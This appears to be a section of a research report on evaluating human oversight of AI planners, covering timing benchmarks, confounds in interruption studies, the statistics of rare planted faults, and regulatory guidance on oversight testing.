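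Each member of the group marked the best point in the conversation for each message to appear, along with the earliest and latest acceptable points. They could also say that the message should not appear at all. They could change their choices after seeing one another's, but they kept 85% of the best points they reconsidered. The group made 1,091 judgments of 384 messages from 35 conversations.

People often accepted the same general period for a message but preferred different points within it. All members chose the same ideal point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77%, everyone found at least one point acceptable. A test that counted only one point per message as correct would have penalized many reasonable choices.

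The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 AI models, some with more than one setting. The models saw one turn at a time and decided whether to send the message immediately. Once they sent it, they could not take it back. In another version, they saw the whole conversation before choosing. People who had not been in the conversations also did the turn-by-turn task:

| | Matched someone's ideal point | Fell within someone's acceptable period |
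|---|---|---|
| Random point | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outside people, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |

In the turn-by-turn version, the models sent 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable period had begun, and only 1.0% after all such periods had ended. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised their rate of matching an ideal point to only 22.4%. The researchers found that 92.8% of the models' justifications for sending a message were based only on its relevance, and 0.14% explicitly mentioned the option of waiting.

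The rules of the task also make early messages likely. Suppose the acceptable period begins after 20 turns, and a model has a 5% chance of wrongly sending the message at each turn before then. It will send it too early 64% of the time. To keep this below 10%, the chance of a mistake at each turn must be about 0.5%. Similarly, a planner that checks every few seconds whether to interrupt can produce many early alerts even if its error rate per check is small.

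Outside people were also early 39.7% of the time. Their lead over the models in matching an ideal point is small enough to be due to chance, and the best model setting matched one more often than they did, at 32.8%. The comparison may also slightly favor people, because the researchers removed participants who appeared to choose the first available turns without regard to the conversation. This would have removed some early messages, and the researchers applied no such filter to the models. The precision of the human figures is also uncertain, because the paper's main text bases them on 192 choices and its appendix on 331.

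The largest gap in the table is between models that saw the whole conversation and models that did not. A replay test that reveals what happens next can therefore make a system look much better than it would be in use. The people who set the standard also knew what happened next. An operator who knows that a target escaped may say that an alarm should have come five minutes earlier, even if nothing suggested trouble at that point.

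The main limitation of replay is that the recording stays the same whatever message the planner sends. A well-timed message might have changed the rest of the conversation, and an accepted schedule would have sent the four vehicles somewhere else. The benchmark also tests one message at a time, so it does not show whether operators would welcome a fifth interruption less than the first.

How timing is scored also matters. *FLUID* (2026), which tests spoken guidance during practical tasks, compared two timing scores with researchers' own ratings. A score that fell gradually as the timing got worse correlated with the ratings at 0.83, while one that recorded only whether the guidance came within an acceptable period correlated at 0.65.

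### Comparisons that isolate timing

A planner that chooses its moments will often interrupt less than the one it replaces. If operators then do better, they may have benefited from the timing or simply from having fewer interruptions. Suppose an experiment with the four-vehicle mission had these invented results:

| Prompts in a ten-minute mission | Targets found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
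| 20, at fixed intervals | 58 |
| 5, at fixed intervals | 64 |
| 5, at random times | 64 |
| 5, at times the planner chooses | 69 |
| 5, at times the planner chooses, with every proposal accepted automatically | 62 |

The new planner finds 11 more targets than the one that prompts 20 times. Cutting the prompts to five at random times accounts for six of those, so only the other five come from choosing the times well. The comparison with no prompts shows that prompting is worthwhile. The last row serves the same purpose as the obedient operator in the earlier experiment, and suggests that a person's judgment adds seven targets.

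Fixed and random timing test slightly different things, because operators can learn to expect a prompt every two minutes. For a strict random comparison, researchers would record the times of one operator's prompts and reuse them in another operator's mission, where different events are happening. Both operators would get the same number of prompts at the same intervals. Even then, a chosen moment may work better because the operator is free or because the new schedule is more valuable. To separate these explanations, researchers could delay some valuable proposals until the operator finishes a task and send others immediately.

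Few experiments on timing have kept the number of interruptions equal across the methods being compared. In the quiz study that used skin sensors, people accepted more help when the system adjusted its timing properly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tested reminders for AI models in simulated conversations, found that adaptive timing did not produce more stable behavior than a fixed schedule and often used at least as many reminders. It recommends that future tests give each method the same number of interventions.

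A fixed schedule can be hard to beat. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) tested a system that chose when to send people their next questionnaire. The system scored 0.818 for timing, but always waiting 12 hours scored 0.780, and the difference could be due to chance. The system had chosen 12 hours in 56 of 75 cases. Without the fixed schedule for comparison, 0.818 would have looked like evidence that the system was good at choosing when to send questionnaires.

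### When failures are rare

Suppose 1 plan in 200 is faulty, and an operator reviews 50 plans in a session. The chance that the session contains no fault at all is:

(199/200)^50 ≈ 78%

Most sessions would therefore not show whether the operator can catch a fault. An evaluation would need about 600 reviews, or 12 sessions, to have a 95% chance of including at least one fault, and one fault is not enough to estimate how often operators catch them.

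Researchers would need roughly 80 faults per system to distinguish reliably between a system with which operators catch 80% of faults and one with which they catch 60%. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual 5% significance level and independent reviews. At the natural fault rate, 80 faults would require 16,000 reviews, or 320 sessions, per system. If researchers planted faults in 1 plan in 10, they would need only 800 reviews, or 16 sessions, per system. In practice they would need more, because reviews by the same person are not independent.

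Planting faults in a test also makes each alarm more likely to be correct. For the earlier planner, which flags 95% of faulty plans and 5% of sound ones, raising the fault rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 increases the share of true alarms from 9% to 68%. The test may therefore not produce the cry-wolf effect that operators would experience in daily use.

The share of requests that are unsafe can reverse a comparison between prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of the requests were unsafe, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the best prompt and 68.3% with the short description. If people approved each kind of request at the same rates but only 1 request in 200 were unsafe, the figures would be about 86% and 91%. In 20,000 requests, people using the best prompt would refuse 31 more unsafe requests but also about 1,160 more legitimate ones. That prompt would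 be the better choice only if an unsafe approval did at least roughly 38 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. The study is too small to estimate that ratio precisely, and people would probably refuse less if unsafe requests were rare.

### How planted faults change behavior

Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Others may have learned what to check, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the 51.4% figure probably overstates how well people would do if they had no reason to expect a fault.

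The order of tasks may also affect how many defects people fix. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence. But if the effect is real, a test that places faults close together will make people look more vigilant than they are.

Researchers also choose which faults to plant, and some are much easier to catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share that people fixed ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A single catch rate therefore depends as much on the chosen faults as on the people checking. Researchers can also plant only faults they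 have thought of, so planted faults are least useful for testing whether people catch problems that the designers failed to foresee.

Evaluators can limit suspicion by giving each person a single planted fault at a random point in a long session, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but this requires many participants. They can also limit it by continuing to plant faults after the system enters service, so that the test conditions match the working conditions. However, this takes up operators' time and may make them doubt the planner, as Bainbridge warned about artificial faults. In live work, the software must also block a planted fault from taking effect if the operator approves it.

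### What regulators and standards ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test this. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that operators have had training, but not that they would notice an error. An experiment can test whether they notice, but it takes time and expertise, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

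The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends tracking how often people detect errors, how often they override the system and how quickly they react. Two of those three measures are misleading on their own, but the checklist also recommends regularly planting anomalies when this would not harm anyone, recording how accurately operators respond, and testing their decisions without the system's help. It is a self-assessment tool and does not establish legal compliance.

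*Human review*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, tells organizations to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload and set target accuracy rates. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. Neither regulator specifies what share of errors reviewers should catch or asks for a comparison between chosen and random interruption times.

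More specific standards are being drafted. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload, interventions triggered by alerts, and testing for automation bias. The draft was open for public comment until October 2026, according to DIN. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

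### What a sound evaluation would report

- **Both kinds of error.** The share of faulty plans that operators caught and the share of sound plans they rejected, because overall accuracy changes with the number of faults in the test.
- **The faults themselves.** How many there were, how hard they were to spot and whether participants expected them, because each of these can change the catch rate.
- **An equal number of prompts at random times.** Without this comparison, the benefit of fewer interruptions can look like the benefit of good timing.
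- **Workload alongside decision quality.** People may find a prompt easy because it gives them too little to check.
- **A sample of decisions that experts have checked.** Approval speed and override rates do not show whether people made the right choices.
- **Trust when the planner is reliable and when it is not.** An average rating cannot show whether trust is calibrated.
- **What operators did when the planner missed a fault.** Responses to alerts reveal compliance, but not whether people rely too much on silence.
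- **What the planner knew at each moment.** A replay that includes later events can make its timing look far better than it would be in live use.
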